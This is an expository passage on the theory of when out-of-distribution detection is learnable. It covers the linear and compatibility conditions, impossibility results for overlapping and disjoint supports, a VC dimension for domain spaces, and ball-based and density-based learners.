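Suppose that the space contains one ID distribution, one OOD distribution and every α, and that the linear condition holds. If a detector's α-risk at α = 1/2 is within ε of the lowest, then the average of the amounts by which its ID risk and OOD risk exceed their lowest values is at most ε. Neither risk can therefore exceed its lowest value by more than 2ε, so the class contains detectors that nearly minimise both risks.

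After n examples, the learner can return a detector whose two risks are each within 2/n of their lowest values, so its excess risk is at most 2/n at every α. The choice of detector depends only on n, not on the examples themselves, because the domain space fixes both distributions and leaves only α unknown.

The argument used the condition only at α = 1/2. If the two sides are equal there, they are equal at every α, so the condition needs to be checked only at that one value.

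### The overlapping intervals again

The earlier example, with ID inputs on [0, 1], OOD inputs on [0.8, 1.8] and detectors that accept x ≤ t, violates the condition. Each risk can be reduced to zero on its own, so the right side is zero at every α. The left side is 0.2·min(α, 1 − α), which peaks at 0.1 when α = 1/2.

| Threshold | Excess risk at α = 0 | Excess risk at α = 0.5 | Excess risk as α approaches 1 |
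|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| t = 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| t = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

As we saw earlier, no threshold keeps its excess risk below 0.1 for every α. Choosing the threshold at random between 0.8 and 1 doesn't help, because it gives the same average risks as t = 0.9.

More training data can't remove this obstacle, since it remains even when the learner is given both distributions exactly. The learner can then compute the likelihood ratio, which is 0 below 0.8, 1 in the overlap and infinite above 1, but it has no threshold on the ratio for classifying inputs in the overlap.

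If the ID distribution has stayed the same, a large batch of unlabelled test inputs could supply the threshold, because we can infer α from the share of inputs that exceed 1. But if the ID distribution may have drifted to match the whole batch, α could also be 0. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves an impossibility result of this kind for detectors that recalibrate themselves on unlabelled test data, where drift and OOD inputs can look the same.

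The size of the obstacle depends on how much the ID and OOD inputs overlap. If the OOD inputs were uniform on [0.999, 1.999] instead, the threshold t = 0.9995 would have an excess risk of at most 0.0005 at every α. The definition would still count this domain as unlearnable because the excess risk doesn't fall to zero, but few users would notice an excess this small.

### Overlap without a conflict

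When the ID and OOD distributions overlap, the linear condition fails if the class of detectors can make each risk zero separately. Many classes can, because they contain one detector that accepts every input and another that flags every input as OOD. If a class lacks such detectors, the condition may still hold despite the overlap.

If the learner in the interval example may only use thresholds of 1 or more, t = 1 has the lowest ID risk, 0, and the lowest OOD risk, 0.2. The linear condition then holds, and a learner that always returns t = 1 has zero excess risk. But the restriction only made the target easier by removing better detectors from the class. At α = 0.8, the excluded threshold t = 0.8 has a quarter of the learner's risk.

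Fang and colleagues conjecture that OOD detection can also be learnable when ID and OOD data overlap, if several ID classes overlap with one another. In the skin-image example, suppose moles and melanomas are equally common and indistinguishable. Flagging an image then has a lower expected loss than guessing its class, so flagging every image minimises the ID risk. It also makes the OOD risk zero, so the two risks don't conflict even if OOD images look exactly like ID images.

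Whether the two risks can be minimised together depends on the loss. Under the 0–1 loss, it is always better to name the most likely class for an ID input and to flag an OOD input. A hypothesis class that can choose its answer separately for every input therefore cannot minimise both risks together if the ID and OOD distributions overlap.

### The impossibility theorem for the total space

The total space contains every domain, and learning fails there for almost any hypothesis class. Fang and colleagues show this assuming only that, for some input x, one detector in the class accepts x and another flags it.

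In one domain, every ID input and every OOD input is the same point x. The detector that accepts x has zero ID risk, and the one that flags x has zero OOD risk, so the right side of the linear condition is zero. But any detector must accept x or flag it, so the lowest α-risk is min(α, 1 − α), which is 1/2 at α = 1/2. The linear condition therefore fails, and OOD detection isn't learnable in the total space.

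No amount of data makes the failure small. If the learner accepts x with probability q, its excess risk is 1 − q at α = 0 and approaches q as α approaches 1. At least one of q and 1 − q is 1/2 or more. In supervised learning, by contrast, a class of two predictors is always learnable, because the learner can tell from a large enough sample which one is better.

Fang and colleagues conclude from their results that we should not expect one algorithm to work in every scenario. The total-space theorem supports this advice only weakly, because it relies on a domain where ID and OOD inputs are identical and nobody would expect a detector to work. More relevantly, a single domain with partial overlap makes a priori-unknown space unlearnable if the class can make each risk zero separately.

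### What changes when α is known

In Garov and Chaudhuri's version, the learner knows α and has to match the lowest α-risk only at that value, so it doesn't matter whether the curve is bent elsewhere. For the overlapping intervals, it can return the best threshold for that α.

Choosing the best t does not require the exact value of α. The lowest α-risk is linear in α between 0 and 1/2, and t = 1 is always best in that range, so it is enough to know that OOD inputs are in the minority.

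Some classes become learnable in the total space when α is known. If the class contains only "accept everything" and "flag everything", their α-risks are α and 1 − α in every domain, so a learner that knows α can pick the better one without seeing any data. The same class is unlearnable in the total space when α is unknown.

With most classes, the learner also has to know where the OOD inputs are. In the earlier example with inputs 1, 2 and 3, knowing α doesn't help the learner choose between its two detectors. The linear condition holds despite this problem, because it applies to each domain separately, and in each domain one of the detectors is perfect.

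### One detector for several OOD distributions

Fang and colleagues therefore introduce a stronger requirement, the compatibility condition. For every ID distribution in the space and every ε > 0, the class must contain a single detector h such that, for every OOD distribution that may accompany that ID distribution,

ID risk of h ≤ lowest ID risk + ε, and

OOD risk of h ≤ lowest OOD risk + ε.

The lowest OOD risk may differ between OOD distributions, but the same h must be used for all of them. If each ID distribution has only one possible OOD distribution, this requirement is equivalent to the linear condition.

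For example, suppose ID inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and each detector accepts everything on one side of a threshold. If the OOD inputs are uniform on either [2, 3] or [4, 5], the detector that accepts x ≤ 1.5 has zero ID risk and zero OOD risk in both cases, so the class of detectors is compatible with the domain space.

If [−2, −1] replaces [4, 5], accepting x ≤ 1.5 is still perfect against [2, 3], but it accepts every OOD input from [−2, −1]. Accepting x ≥ −0.5 has the opposite problem. Each domain has a perfect detector, so the linear condition holds. But any detector that accepts some ID inputs also accepts all the OOD inputs on one side, so compatibility fails. The training samples are the same in both domains, so the learner can't tell from them which side to flag.

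The learner can spread its mistakes across the domains by choosing at random. But for every detector in this class, the ID risk and the two possible OOD risks add up to at least 1. The learner's average risks therefore also add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/3 or more, however much data the learner has.

Adding the detector that accepts exactly [0, 1] would solve the problem. A larger class can therefore make OOD detection easier, whereas in supervised learning people usually worry that a larger class will overfit.

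This conflict would have violated the linear condition if the domain space had also contained a mixture of the two OOD distributions. Suppose half the OOD inputs come from [2, 3] and half from [−2, −1]. The lowest ID risk and the lowest OOD risk are still zero, but the lowest α-risk at α = 1/2 is 0.25. Fang and colleagues use a version of the linear condition that covers such mixtures in some of their proofs.

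### Finitely many ID distributions

Fang and colleagues' theorem for finite-ID-distribution spaces says that, if the input space is bounded, OOD detection is learnable exactly when the compatibility condition holds. The excess risk can then fall at a rate of

O(1/√(n^(1−θ)))

for any θ between 0 and 1. This is slightly slower than 1/√n. With θ = 0.2 and 10,000 examples, for instance, it gives 0.025 instead of 0.01, ignoring constant factors.

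The proof that compatibility is sufficient uses a learner that treats the task as recognising a known ID distribution. For each ID distribution on the list, the learner has a reference sample and a sequence of detectors that come ever closer to minimising all the relevant risks. It compares the training sample with each reference sample using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions, and returns a detector prepared for the closest match.

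This works because finitely many different distributions have some smallest distance c > 0 between them, so a large enough sample will almost always identify the right one. The closer the distributions are, the more examples this takes.

The stated rate is conservative, because the chance of confusing two known distributions falls exponentially with the number of examples. Suppose every ID input is 0 or 1, and 1 has probability 0.5 under one ID distribution and 0.9 under the other. After 100 examples, a likelihood comparison picks the wrong distribution with probability less than 1 in 50,000.

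The proof that compatibility is necessary has a gap. If the learner succeeds on average in a domain, then it learns a good detector for that domain from at least one training sample. Fang and colleagues treat this detector as good for every accompanying OOD distribution, but the sample that yields a good detector might differ from one OOD distribution to another.

Compatibility is easy to prove when each ID distribution has only m possible OOD distributions. Suppose the learner's average excess ID risk and its average excess OOD risk against each of the m distributions are all at most ε. These m + 1 averages add up to at most (m + 1)ε, so at least one sample must produce a detector whose excess risks add up to at most (m + 1)ε. Each of that detector's excess risks is then also at most (m + 1)ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the class is compatible.

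With infinitely many OOD distributions, the claim is false. Suppose ID inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and each OOD distribution always produces the same point, with one distribution for every point in [2, 3]. For every z in [2, 3], the class contains one detector, which accepts only [0, 1] and z. Compatibility fails because each detector accepts all OOD inputs when the OOD point is its z. But a learner can use its first training example s to choose the detector with z = 2 + s. This z has zero probability of being the OOD point, so the learner's average risk is zero after one example.

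The learner here uses its sample as a source of random numbers. If learners may randomise, a weaker condition is enough. For each ID distribution, there must be a way to choose a detector at random that nearly minimises the ID risk and every possible OOD risk on average. This condition is also necessary, because a successful learner chooses detectors this way.

### How realistic a finite list is

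Bounded inputs are a mild assumption, since pixel values have a fixed range. Compatibility is also easy to satisfy if the ID and OOD supports are disjoint and, for each ID distribution, the class contains the detector that accepts exactly its support. Compatibility fails if the OOD distribution can be anything and the class contains both a detector that accepts every input and one that flags every input.

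A finite list of ID distributions is much harder to justify. Fang and colleagues point out that developers have only finitely many ID datasets, but the theorem's learner has to know in advance which distributions are possible. Someone who trains a detector on scans from a new hospital usually wants it to learn what those scans look like, but this learner can only match the scans to a distribution already on its list.

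The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many ID distributions, even if compatibility holds. In the earlier four-input example, each ID distribution has one OOD distribution and a perfect detector, so the class is compatible, but no learner succeeds. As k grows, the ID distribution of domain k gets closer to that of the base domain, so no minimum distance c separates them and lets the learner tell them apart. Garov and Chaudhuri refuted a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that would have given a more general positive result.

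### Density-based spaces

Fang and colleagues' other positive result allows infinitely many ID distributions but requires the density of the equal mixture of D_in and D_out to be between 1/b and b throughout the support of a known measure μ. They prove that OOD detection is learnable at the same rate as before if the input space has finite size under μ, every domain has a perfect detector in the class of detectors, and that class has finite Natarajan dimension. The Natarajan dimension extends the VC dimension to more than two labels and equals it for two-way detectors. The finite-size condition adds little, because a density of at least 1/b already limits the size of μ's support to b.

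The learner considers only detectors that make no mistakes on the training sample. Among these, it chooses one that flags as many reference points drawn from μ as possible. If it can measure sizes under μ exactly, it instead chooses the detector that accepts the smallest region.

To see why this also controls the OOD risk, let A* be the region that a perfect detector accepts, A the region that the learner's detector accepts, and r the ID risk of the learner's detector.

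1. Inside A*, the OOD density is zero, so the ID density must be at least 2/b to keep the mixture above 1/b. The part of A* that the learner misses therefore has size at most rb/2.
2. The perfect detector also fits the training sample, so the learner would have chosen it if A* were smaller than A. The part of A outside A* is therefore no larger than the part of A* that the learner misses.
3. Outside A*, the ID density is zero and the OOD density is at most 2b. The OOD risk is therefore at most 2b × rb/2 = b²r.

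A finite VC dimension ensures that r becomes small as the sample grows, just as in supervised learning. With b = 2, an ID risk of 0.01 guarantees an OOD risk of at most 0.04. The learner can measure only the ID risk, but the density bounds relate the two risks, so reducing the ID risk also limits the OOD risk.

The same bounds explain why compatibility holds here. If μ is length on [0, 1], b is 2 and ID inputs are uniform on [0, 0.5], then every OOD distribution has a density of at least 1 throughout the rest of the interval. Their densities can vary within that region, but they all cover exactly the same region, so the same detector is perfect against all of them.

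Requiring a perfect detector rules out overlap between ID and OOD inputs, which the density bounds alone would allow. It also means that someone has to choose a class of detectors that can separate ID from OOD inputs in every possible domain, without seeing the OOD inputs.

The lower density bound is hard to satisfy for images. If μ gives equal weight to every possible array of pixel values, almost all of its probability lies on images that look like static, and the OOD distribution would have to cover them. If μ is instead a distribution of natural photographs and the ID images are cats, the OOD images must include every other kind of photograph that μ covers. An application whose only OOD images are aeroplanes would violate the bound.

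The constant b can also be very large when inputs have many coordinates. Suppose the mixture has 100 independent coordinates, and the density of each falls linearly from 4/3 at 0 to 2/3 at 1. None of these densities is far from uniform, but the lowest value of the joint density is (2/3)^100, so b must be at least (3/2)^100, or about 4 × 10^17. The bound b²r then guarantees nothing unless the ID risk is below about 10^(−35).

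## Why disjoint supports are not enough

If the ID and OOD supports share no point, the detector that accepts exactly the ID support makes no mistakes. But a large ID sample doesn't guarantee that a learner can find this detector, or one almost as good, even when the learner may accept any set of inputs. The learner can't tell a gap in the ID support from a place where it hasn't seen an example yet. In supervised learning, by contrast, if a class of finite VC dimension contains a perfect predictor, then any predictor in the class that fits a large enough sample is nearly perfect.

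### Classes of finite VC dimension

Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection isn't learnable in the separate space, which contains every domain with disjoint supports, if the hypothesis class meets three conditions:

- Its VC dimension is finite, after merging the ID classes into a single "accept" label.
- For every input, some detector in the class flags it.
- There is no limit to how many inputs a detector in the class can accept.

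Intervals on a line meet all three. Suppose the ID inputs are 1 and 3, equally often, and the OOD input is always 2. The interval [1, 3] has zero ID risk and the interval [5, 6] has zero OOD risk, but every interval that accepts both 1 and 3 also accepts 2. At α = 1/2 the lowest α-risk is 1/4, which the learner gets by accepting 1 and flagging 2 and 3. No interval minimises both risks, so learning fails.

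The general proof finds a similar conflict in any class that meets the conditions. Let v be the VC dimension, and take v + 2 inputs that some detector in the class accepts together. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the class can produce at most 2^(v+2) − v − 3 of the 2^(v+2) possible labellings of these inputs, so at least three are missing. "Accept all" isn't missing, and "flag all" accounts for at most one of the missing labellings, so some missing labelling accepts a non-empty set A and flags a non-empty set B.

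Let the ID inputs be uniform on A, and let the OOD input always be the same point z in B. The separate space contains one such domain for each z, and the training samples are the same in all of them. Because the space also contains every value of α, a successful learner must bring both risks close to their lowest values.

1. Some detector in the class accepts all of A, so the lowest ID risk is zero. As the sample grows, the learner must accept all of A with probability approaching 1.
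2. For each z in B, some detector flags z, so the lowest OOD risk is zero. The learner must flag z with probability approaching 1.
3. A and B are finite, so with enough data the learner must sometimes do all of this at once. But no detector in the class accepts A and flags B.

The condition on the number of accepted inputs matters because the class of detectors that accept at most one point has VC dimension 1 and is learnable in the separate space. The learner accepts only the most frequent training example, which is never OOD, and its ID risk approaches the lowest the class allows. But if the ID inputs are spread over many points, that lowest risk is close to 1, so the detector is useless.

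The theorem's proof relies on domains for which the class contains no perfect detector. Garov and Chaudhuri therefore attribute the failure to the class not being expressive enough, so a richer class might still work.

### Finitely many possible inputs

When the set of possible inputs is finite, a rich enough hypothesis class makes OOD detection learnable in the separate space. Fang and colleagues consider a single ID class and assume that the hypothesis class includes a detector that accepts every input and, for each input, a detector that flags it. OOD detection is then learnable exactly when the hypothesis class contains every possible detector, except perhaps the one that flags every input. With three possible inputs, it must contain at least seven of the eight possible detectors.

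The argument about A and B shows why. Suppose the class lacks the detector that accepts 1 and 3 and flags 2, and let 1 and 3 be the ID inputs and 2 be the OOD input. "Accept everything" has zero ID risk and some other detector flags 2, but no detector in the class does both. The class doesn't need "flag everything" because every domain has at least one ID input.

With such a class, the learner can accept exactly the inputs it has seen in training. It never accepts an OOD input, and its ID risk is the total probability of the ID inputs it hasn't seen. An input with probability p is missing from n examples with probability (1 − p)^n, so it adds p(1 − p)^n to the average ID risk. This is at most 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. With k possible inputs,

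average ID risk ≤ k/(en).

For three inputs and 100 examples, the bound is 1.1%. It holds for every ID distribution, so the learning is uniform.

The learner needs such a large class because any set of inputs might be the ID support. But the learner only memorises its examples, so the bound requires a huge number of them. There are about 10^236 black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, so the bound is uninformative until the learner has more than 10^235 examples.

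Fang and colleagues prove that a separate detector and classifier can succeed in the same way when there are several ID classes. The class of two-way detectors must again contain every possible detector, except perhaps the one that flags every input, and the loss for misclassifying an ID input must never exceed the loss for flagging it.

### Gaps too small to notice

When there are infinitely many possible inputs, the class of all subsets has infinite VC dimension, so the impossibility theorem above doesn't apply to it. If the inputs are whole numbers, this class is enough for non-uniform learning. The earlier learner that tests itself on fresh ID examples works in every domain with disjoint supports if its test tolerates a small share of flagged examples.

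Memorising the training examples doesn't help on the real line, because a new ID input usually differs from all of them, so the learner has to accept some points it hasn't seen. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that even non-uniform learning on the real line is impossible in the separate space when all subsets are allowed and α is known.

The proof starts from a base domain in which ID inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the OOD input is always 2. A non-uniform learner must eventually stop in this domain, so it almost always stops within some number M of examples, say 1,000.

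The OOD input can instead be a point y between 0 and 1. Removing only y from the ID distribution would leave y in the ID support, because ID inputs would still come arbitrarily close to it. Garov and Chaudhuri therefore cut an open interval containing y out of [0, 1]. They move the interval's probability to the point 3, so that the ID distribution doesn't change anywhere else. The ID support is now the rest of [0, 1] together with 3, so it no longer contains y.

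If the gap has length one millionth, a sample of 1,000 examples contains a 3 with probability at most 0.1%. Without a 3, the sample could have come from the base domain, so the learner stops at the same point and returns the same detector. Drawing more examples would eventually reveal this gap, but the same argument would then apply with a shorter one.

To turn this into a bound, let λ be the learner's highest average α-risk in any domain. The following steps omit terms that vanish as the gap shrinks.

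1. When y is the OOD input, the OOD risk is the probability that the learner accepts y. So α times this probability is at most λ, and the learner accepts each y with probability at most λ/α.
2. Averaging over all y, the learner accepts at most a share λ/α of the interval [0, 1].
3. In the base domain, its ID risk is therefore at least 1 − λ/α, so λ ≥ (1 − α)(1 − λ/α). Rearranging gives

λ ≥ α(1 − α).

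A non-uniform learner with accuracy and failure probability both set to α(1 − α)/3 would have an average risk of at most two thirds of this bound, so no such learner exists.

The bound is 0.16 at α = 0.2 and 0.25 at α = 0.5. A learner that ignores its inputs has a risk of min(α, 1 − α), which is 0.2 and 0.5, so the bound seems to leave some room for improvement. But the argument counts only the OOD mistakes in the domains with gaps, and the learner flags ID inputs there too. If it accepts a share q of [0, 1] on average, its ID risk in each of these domains is about 1 − q, and its OOD risk averaged over all y is about q. Its average α-risk is then about

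(1 − α)(1 − q) + αq,

which is at least min(α, 1 − α) for every q. In the worst case, then, no learner can guarantee a lower risk than one that always accepts or always flags.

Garov and Chaudhuri note that the construction also works with distributions that have densities. For example, we could spread the OOD inputs over a short interval inside the gap instead of placing them all at a single point, and spread the probability at 3 over another short interval.

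### Success that the learner can't recognise

Disjoint supports allow consistency, although the learner's training data never show how close its risk is to zero. On the real line, a learner can accept every point within 1/√n of one of its n training examples. Its ID risk falls to zero because the examples fill the ID support faster than this distance shrinks. Its OOD risk falls to zero because the share of OOD inputs within 1/√n of the ID support vanishes as n grows when the supports are disjoint.

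This can take a very long time. If y lies in the middle of a gap of length one millionth, the learner keeps accepting y until it has seen about 4 trillion examples. Until then its OOD risk is 1, even though its ID risk looks very low on any test.

The table shows what is possible when the supports are disjoint and the learner may return any subset of the inputs.

| Possible inputs | One sample size is enough for every domain | The learner can tell when to stop | The risk approaches zero in each domain |
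|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whole numbers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Real line | No | No | Yes |

### Two versions of a conjecture

In 2022, Fang and colleagues conjectured that if a hypothesis class is agnostically learnable in supervised learning, then OOD detection is learnable exactly when the compatibility condition holds. This condition requires that one detector can work for every OOD distribution that may accompany a given ID distribution.

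Garov and Chaudhuri restate the conjecture. They keep only the claim that the condition is sufficient for learnability, and they require a suitable detector for each domain separately. The detector can therefore differ between OOD distributions, even when the ID distribution is the same. This condition is easier to meet, so the restated conjecture applies to more cases and is easier to refute.

The counterexample uses the domains with gaps and the class of detectors that accept all of [0, 1] except one point. This class has VC dimension 1, because no detector in it flags two points of [0, 1]. The example needs two small corrections. The detectors must also accept 3, since the domains with gaps put some ID probability there, and the OOD input in the base domain must then be 2 instead of the 3 printed in this passage of the paper. With these changes, each domain has a perfect detector in the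 class but no learner succeeds, so the restated conjecture is false.

The same example doesn't refute the original conjecture. Garov and Chaudhuri allow the OOD input to be any point in a gap, so one ID distribution is paired with infinitely many OOD distributions. Each detector flags one point in the gap and accepts the rest, so the compatibility condition fails. The original conjecture therefore correctly implies that learning is impossible.

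We can repair the example by allowing only the midpoint of each gap as an OOD input. Each ID distribution then has one OOD distribution and one perfect detector, so compatibility holds. The impossibility proof still works, because it needs only arbitrarily short gaps around each y. The repaired example therefore also refutes the original conjecture.

The earlier example with four inputs refutes this half of the conjecture more simply, but a larger class would have solved the problem there, and no larger class helps with the gaps. The other half, that learning requires compatibility, fails in the earlier example where the learner used its first training example as a random number, because the class in that example has VC dimension 1.

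### A VC dimension for domain spaces

Since the VC dimension of the hypothesis class doesn't determine whether OOD detection is learnable, Garov and Chaudhuri define a VC dimension for the domain space. A domain space shatters a finite set of inputs if, for every way of splitting the set in two, it contains a domain whose ID support includes exactly one part and whose OOD support includes exactly the other. The VC dimension of the domain space is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest one.

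The separate space on the line has infinite VC dimension, because any finite set of points can be split in any way. A space whose only domain has ID inputs on [0, 1] and OOD inputs on [2, 3] has VC dimension 0, because the role of every point is fixed.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that infinite VC dimension prevents supervised learning because the labels on a large shattered set can be arbitrary bits, which no algorithm can reliably guess. Garov and Chaudhuri extend this to OOD detection with a no-free-lunch theorem. They prove that uniform learning is impossible, even with all subsets allowed, if the domain space has infinite VC dimension and is closed under mass shifting, meaning that whenever it contains a domain, it also contains every other domain with the same two supports. Without this closure condition, the shattered points might carry so little probability that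 mistakes on them would hardly matter.

To prove the theorem, suppose a learner never uses more than N examples. Take 3N points that the space shatters, choose 2N of them at random, and let the ID inputs be uniform on those and the OOD inputs uniform on the remaining N. If the supports contain other points, mass shifting lets us make their total probability as small as we like, so we can ignore them.

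1. Suppose the learner has seen d different points, where d is at most N. Every choice of 2N points that includes these d gives the sample the same probability, so all such choices remain equally likely. Each of the 3N − d unseen points is therefore OOD with probability N/(3N − d) and ID with probability (2N − d)/(3N − d).
2. An OOD point carries 1/N of the OOD probability, so accepting an unseen point adds α/(3N − d) to the average α-risk. An ID point carries 1/(2N) of the ID probability, so flagging an unseen point adds (1 − α)(2N − d)/(2N(3N − d)).
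3. Even if the learner takes the cheaper option at all 3N − d unseen points, its average α-risk is at least the smaller of α and (1 − α)(2N − d)/(2N). Since d is at most N, this is at least

min{α, (1 − α)/2}.

This is an average over the random choices of ID points, so at least one choice gives a domain where the learner's average risk is this high. Garov and Chaudhuri describe the sample as N uniform draws from all 3N points. This isn't quite right, because repeated points are more likely than they would be under uniform draws, but the error doesn't affect the bound, which holds for every possible sample.

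At α = 0.2, the bound is 0.2, which equals the risk of accepting everything. The two are equal for every α up to 1/3. Above that, the bound is lower than the risk of ignoring the input. At α = 0.5, for example, the bound is 0.25 and that risk is 0.5. The gap arises because there are only 2N ID points, so N examples can include half of them. With 100N ID points and N OOD points, the examples include at most 1% of the ID points, and the bound at α = 0.5 rises to 0.495.

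The theorem rules out only uniform learning. Domains with disjoint supports on the whole numbers also have infinite VC dimension, but non-uniform learning is still possible for them. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to spaces whose distributions must have densities, because those distributions can't concentrate on finitely many points. Garov and Chaudhuri give a second version for such spaces that uses small disjoint regions instead of points.

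### Why a small VC dimension doesn't help

In supervised learning, a finite VC dimension is also sufficient for learning, but this isn't true for domain spaces. For example, the space of domains with gaps has VC dimension 1 but isn't even non-uniformly learnable. Its VC dimension is 1 because each OOD distribution produces only one point, so two points can never both be OOD.

The VC dimension might be small here only because the OOD supports are so simple, in which case the definition would not reflect how complicated the ID supports are. Garov and Chaudhuri therefore also measure the VC dimension of each collection of supports separately. In the space with gaps, it is 2 for the ID supports and 1 for the OOD supports.

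They then give an example in which both are 1 and uniform learning still fails. Each domain is defined by two whole numbers, n and m, with m between 1 and n. The ID distribution gives probability 1/n to every number from 1 to n except m, and spreads the remaining 1/n over all numbers larger than n. Its support is every positive whole number except m. The OOD input is always m.

The learner faces the same problem as with the points on a circle. If n is 2,000 and the learner has 999 examples, flagging every unseen number up to 2,000 flags at least half the ID inputs, while accepting them all accepts every OOD input. Choosing m at random gives the same lower bound, min{α, (1 − α)/2}, and n can grow with the learner's sample size.

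A non-uniform learner can succeed in this example. It can estimate n from how often the most common numbers appear, then keep drawing until it is almost certain that the only number up to n it hasn't seen is the OOD one. So the example shows that simple supports don't guarantee a single sample size that works for every domain. The domains with gaps show that even non-uniform learning can be impossible when the domain space has VC dimension 1.

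Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a positive result for disjoint supports when the ID supports have VC dimension 1. It requires the space to contain an ID support that no OOD input falls in, whichever domain the learner faces. The learner must also be able to check, for any two inputs, whether some domain has the first inside or outside its ID support and the second inside or outside its OOD support, for each of the four combinations.

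For example, suppose the ID support is always [0, a] for some unknown a of at least 1, and OOD inputs always lie above a. Then [0, 1] is safe, so the learner can accept it and everything up to the largest training example. As in the threshold problem at the start, log(1/δ)/ε examples are enough. In the example with n and m, no ID support is safe, because each one contains the OOD inputs of other domains.

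## Assumptions that make detection learnable

If the ID and OOD supports only have to be disjoint, a learner on the real line can safely accept only its own training examples, because OOD inputs could lie arbitrarily close to any of them. Garov and Chaudhuri therefore restrict the domain space further and give a learner for each case they find learnable. These learners are all variations on a single procedure.

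### Accepting only what cannot be OOD

Given a training sample, the procedure considers every domain in the space whose ID support contains all the examples. It flags each point that lies in the OOD support of at least one of these domains, and accepts everything else. The true domain is always one of them, so the procedure flags the entire true OOD support. Its OOD risk is therefore zero for every sample size.

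New examples can only rule out domains, so the accepted region never shrinks and the ID risk never rises. In the earlier space with three domains, two remain possible after a training example at 0.4. A has ID inputs on [0, 1] and OOD inputs on [2, 3], and C has ID inputs on [0, 3] and OOD inputs on [4, 5]. The procedure therefore flags [2, 3] and [4, 5]. If C is the true domain, this flags a third of the ID inputs until an example above 1 rules out A. If A is the true domain, C always remains possible, because the procedure doesn't account for how improbable the sample would be under C. Flagging [4, 5] is harmless in this case because A has no ID inputs there.

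The same idea appears in research on learning from positive examples, where a learner that never accepts a negative input is said to have one-sided error. Ben-David and colleagues trace this research to a 1987 paper by Natarajan.

In the separate space, the procedure accepts only the training examples, which is not enough on the real line. A useful assumption must therefore guarantee that some points near or between the training examples are safe to accept, or at least that few OOD inputs fall there.

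If the procedure's ID risk approaches zero in every domain, OOD detection is non-uniformly learnable, because the learner can again test its detector on fresh ID examples to decide when to stop. This test doesn't measure OOD risk, but the procedure already guarantees that OOD risk is zero. Garov and Chaudhuri also allow procedures with a small OOD risk, provided that it is certain to fall below any chosen level once the sample reaches a size that doesn't depend on the domain.

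### Balls around the training examples

If the ID and OOD supports are more than τ apart in every domain, no OOD input can lie within τ of a training example. A learner that knows τ therefore accepts every point within τ of at least one example, so the accepted region is a union of balls of radius τ. For the space of all such domains, the general procedure accepts exactly the same region, because any point farther than τ from every example could still be OOD.

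The OOD risk is zero, and a covering argument bounds the ID risk.

1. Divide the ID support into k cells of diameter at most τ. If a cell contains a training example, the ball around that example covers the whole cell.
2. The learner therefore flags an ID input only if no training example fell in its cell. As in the case of finitely many inputs, each cell adds at most 1/(e·n) to the average ID risk after n examples.
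3. Adding up the k cells gives

average ID risk ≤ k/(e·n).

The cells appear only in the proof, so the learner doesn't have to construct them. If the ID support is an interval of length 1 and τ is 0.1, ten cells are enough, and 74 examples bring the average ID risk below 0.05. Garov and Chaudhuri give a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ rather than on average, which takes (k/ε)·log(k/δ) examples. (They print ε in place of δ inside the logarithm.) For ε = δ = 0.05, this formula gives about 1,060 examples.

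The number of cells grows very quickly with the dimension. In a ten-dimensional unit cube, cells of diameter 0.1 are small cubes with sides of 0.1/√10, or about 0.032. Covering the unit cube takes 32 of them along each side, or 32^10 ≈ 10^15 in total, and the bound is then about 8 × 10^15 examples.

A better learner would have the same problem. The cube contains a grid of 10^10 points more than 0.1 apart, and each could be ID or OOD. By the no-free-lunch argument, no learner with 3 billion examples can guarantee an average α-risk below 0.25 at α = 1/2.

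But k is the number of cells needed to cover the ID support, which may be much smaller than the cube. If the ID inputs all lie on a curve of length 1 inside the cube, ten cells are enough again, and so are 74 examples. The ball learner works without being given the curve's location. Real data may have structure like this, but a guarantee for every domain requires assuming a limit on k.

The learner also needs the right τ. Suppose it assumes a gap of 0.1, but the ID inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the OOD inputs on [1.05, 1.15]. With enough training examples, it accepts everything up to almost 1.1, which includes about half the OOD inputs.

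### Why uniform learning needs a bounded ID support

Without a limit on the size of the ID support, k has no limit either. For example, the ID inputs might be spread evenly over a million points, each 2τ from the next. A ball around one example then covers no other point. The learner faces the same problem as with whole numbers, and the no-free-lunch theorem rules out uniform learning.

If the learner knows the ID support has diameter below R, it can calculate a sufficient k before seeing any data, so a single sample size works for every domain. Fang and colleagues assume instead that the whole input space is compact, which for real vectors means closed and bounded. Garov and Chaudhuri's condition is weaker because it allows OOD inputs to lie arbitrarily far away.

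Non-uniform learning is possible without the bound. For example, suppose the ID inputs are uniform on an interval of unknown length and τ is 0.1. The covering bound requires 74 examples if the length is 1 and about 74,000 if it is 1,000. The learner can tell which case applies by testing its detector on fresh ID examples.

Garov and Chaudhuri also describe a learner that first measures the spread of the ID data. It draws one example, then (2/ε)·log(2/δ) more, and records the largest distance from the first example to any other. For ε = δ = 0.05, this takes 148 further examples. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, a ball of that radius around the first example contains at least 1 − ε/2 of the ID probability. The learner can then ignore everything outside the ball and calculate how many examples it needs inside.

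### Smooth densities instead of a gap

The supports can be arbitrarily close to each other if a density falls to zero gradually towards the other support. The Hölder condition ensures this gradual fall by limiting the change in a density over a distance d to C·d^γ.

The first assumption is that the OOD density is Hölder continuous. As we saw earlier, few OOD inputs can then fall close to a training example, so a learner can accept small balls around its examples with little OOD risk. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof uses a grid instead of balls, and the learner accepts every grid cell that contains a training example.

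For example, let C = γ = 1, and suppose the learner knows that the ID support lies in a particular interval of length 4. It divides the interval into 320 cells of length 0.0125. The OOD density is at most 0.0125 in any accepted cell, so the OOD risk is at most 4 × 0.0125 = 0.05 for any sample. With about 56,000 examples, the ID risk is also at most 0.05 with probability 95%.

If the ID density is Hölder continuous instead, the OOD inputs may all be at one point just outside the ID support. Small balls are then unsafe because a single ball could contain every OOD input. But the ID density near that point must be low, so the learner can exclude the point by accepting only cells that contain many training examples.

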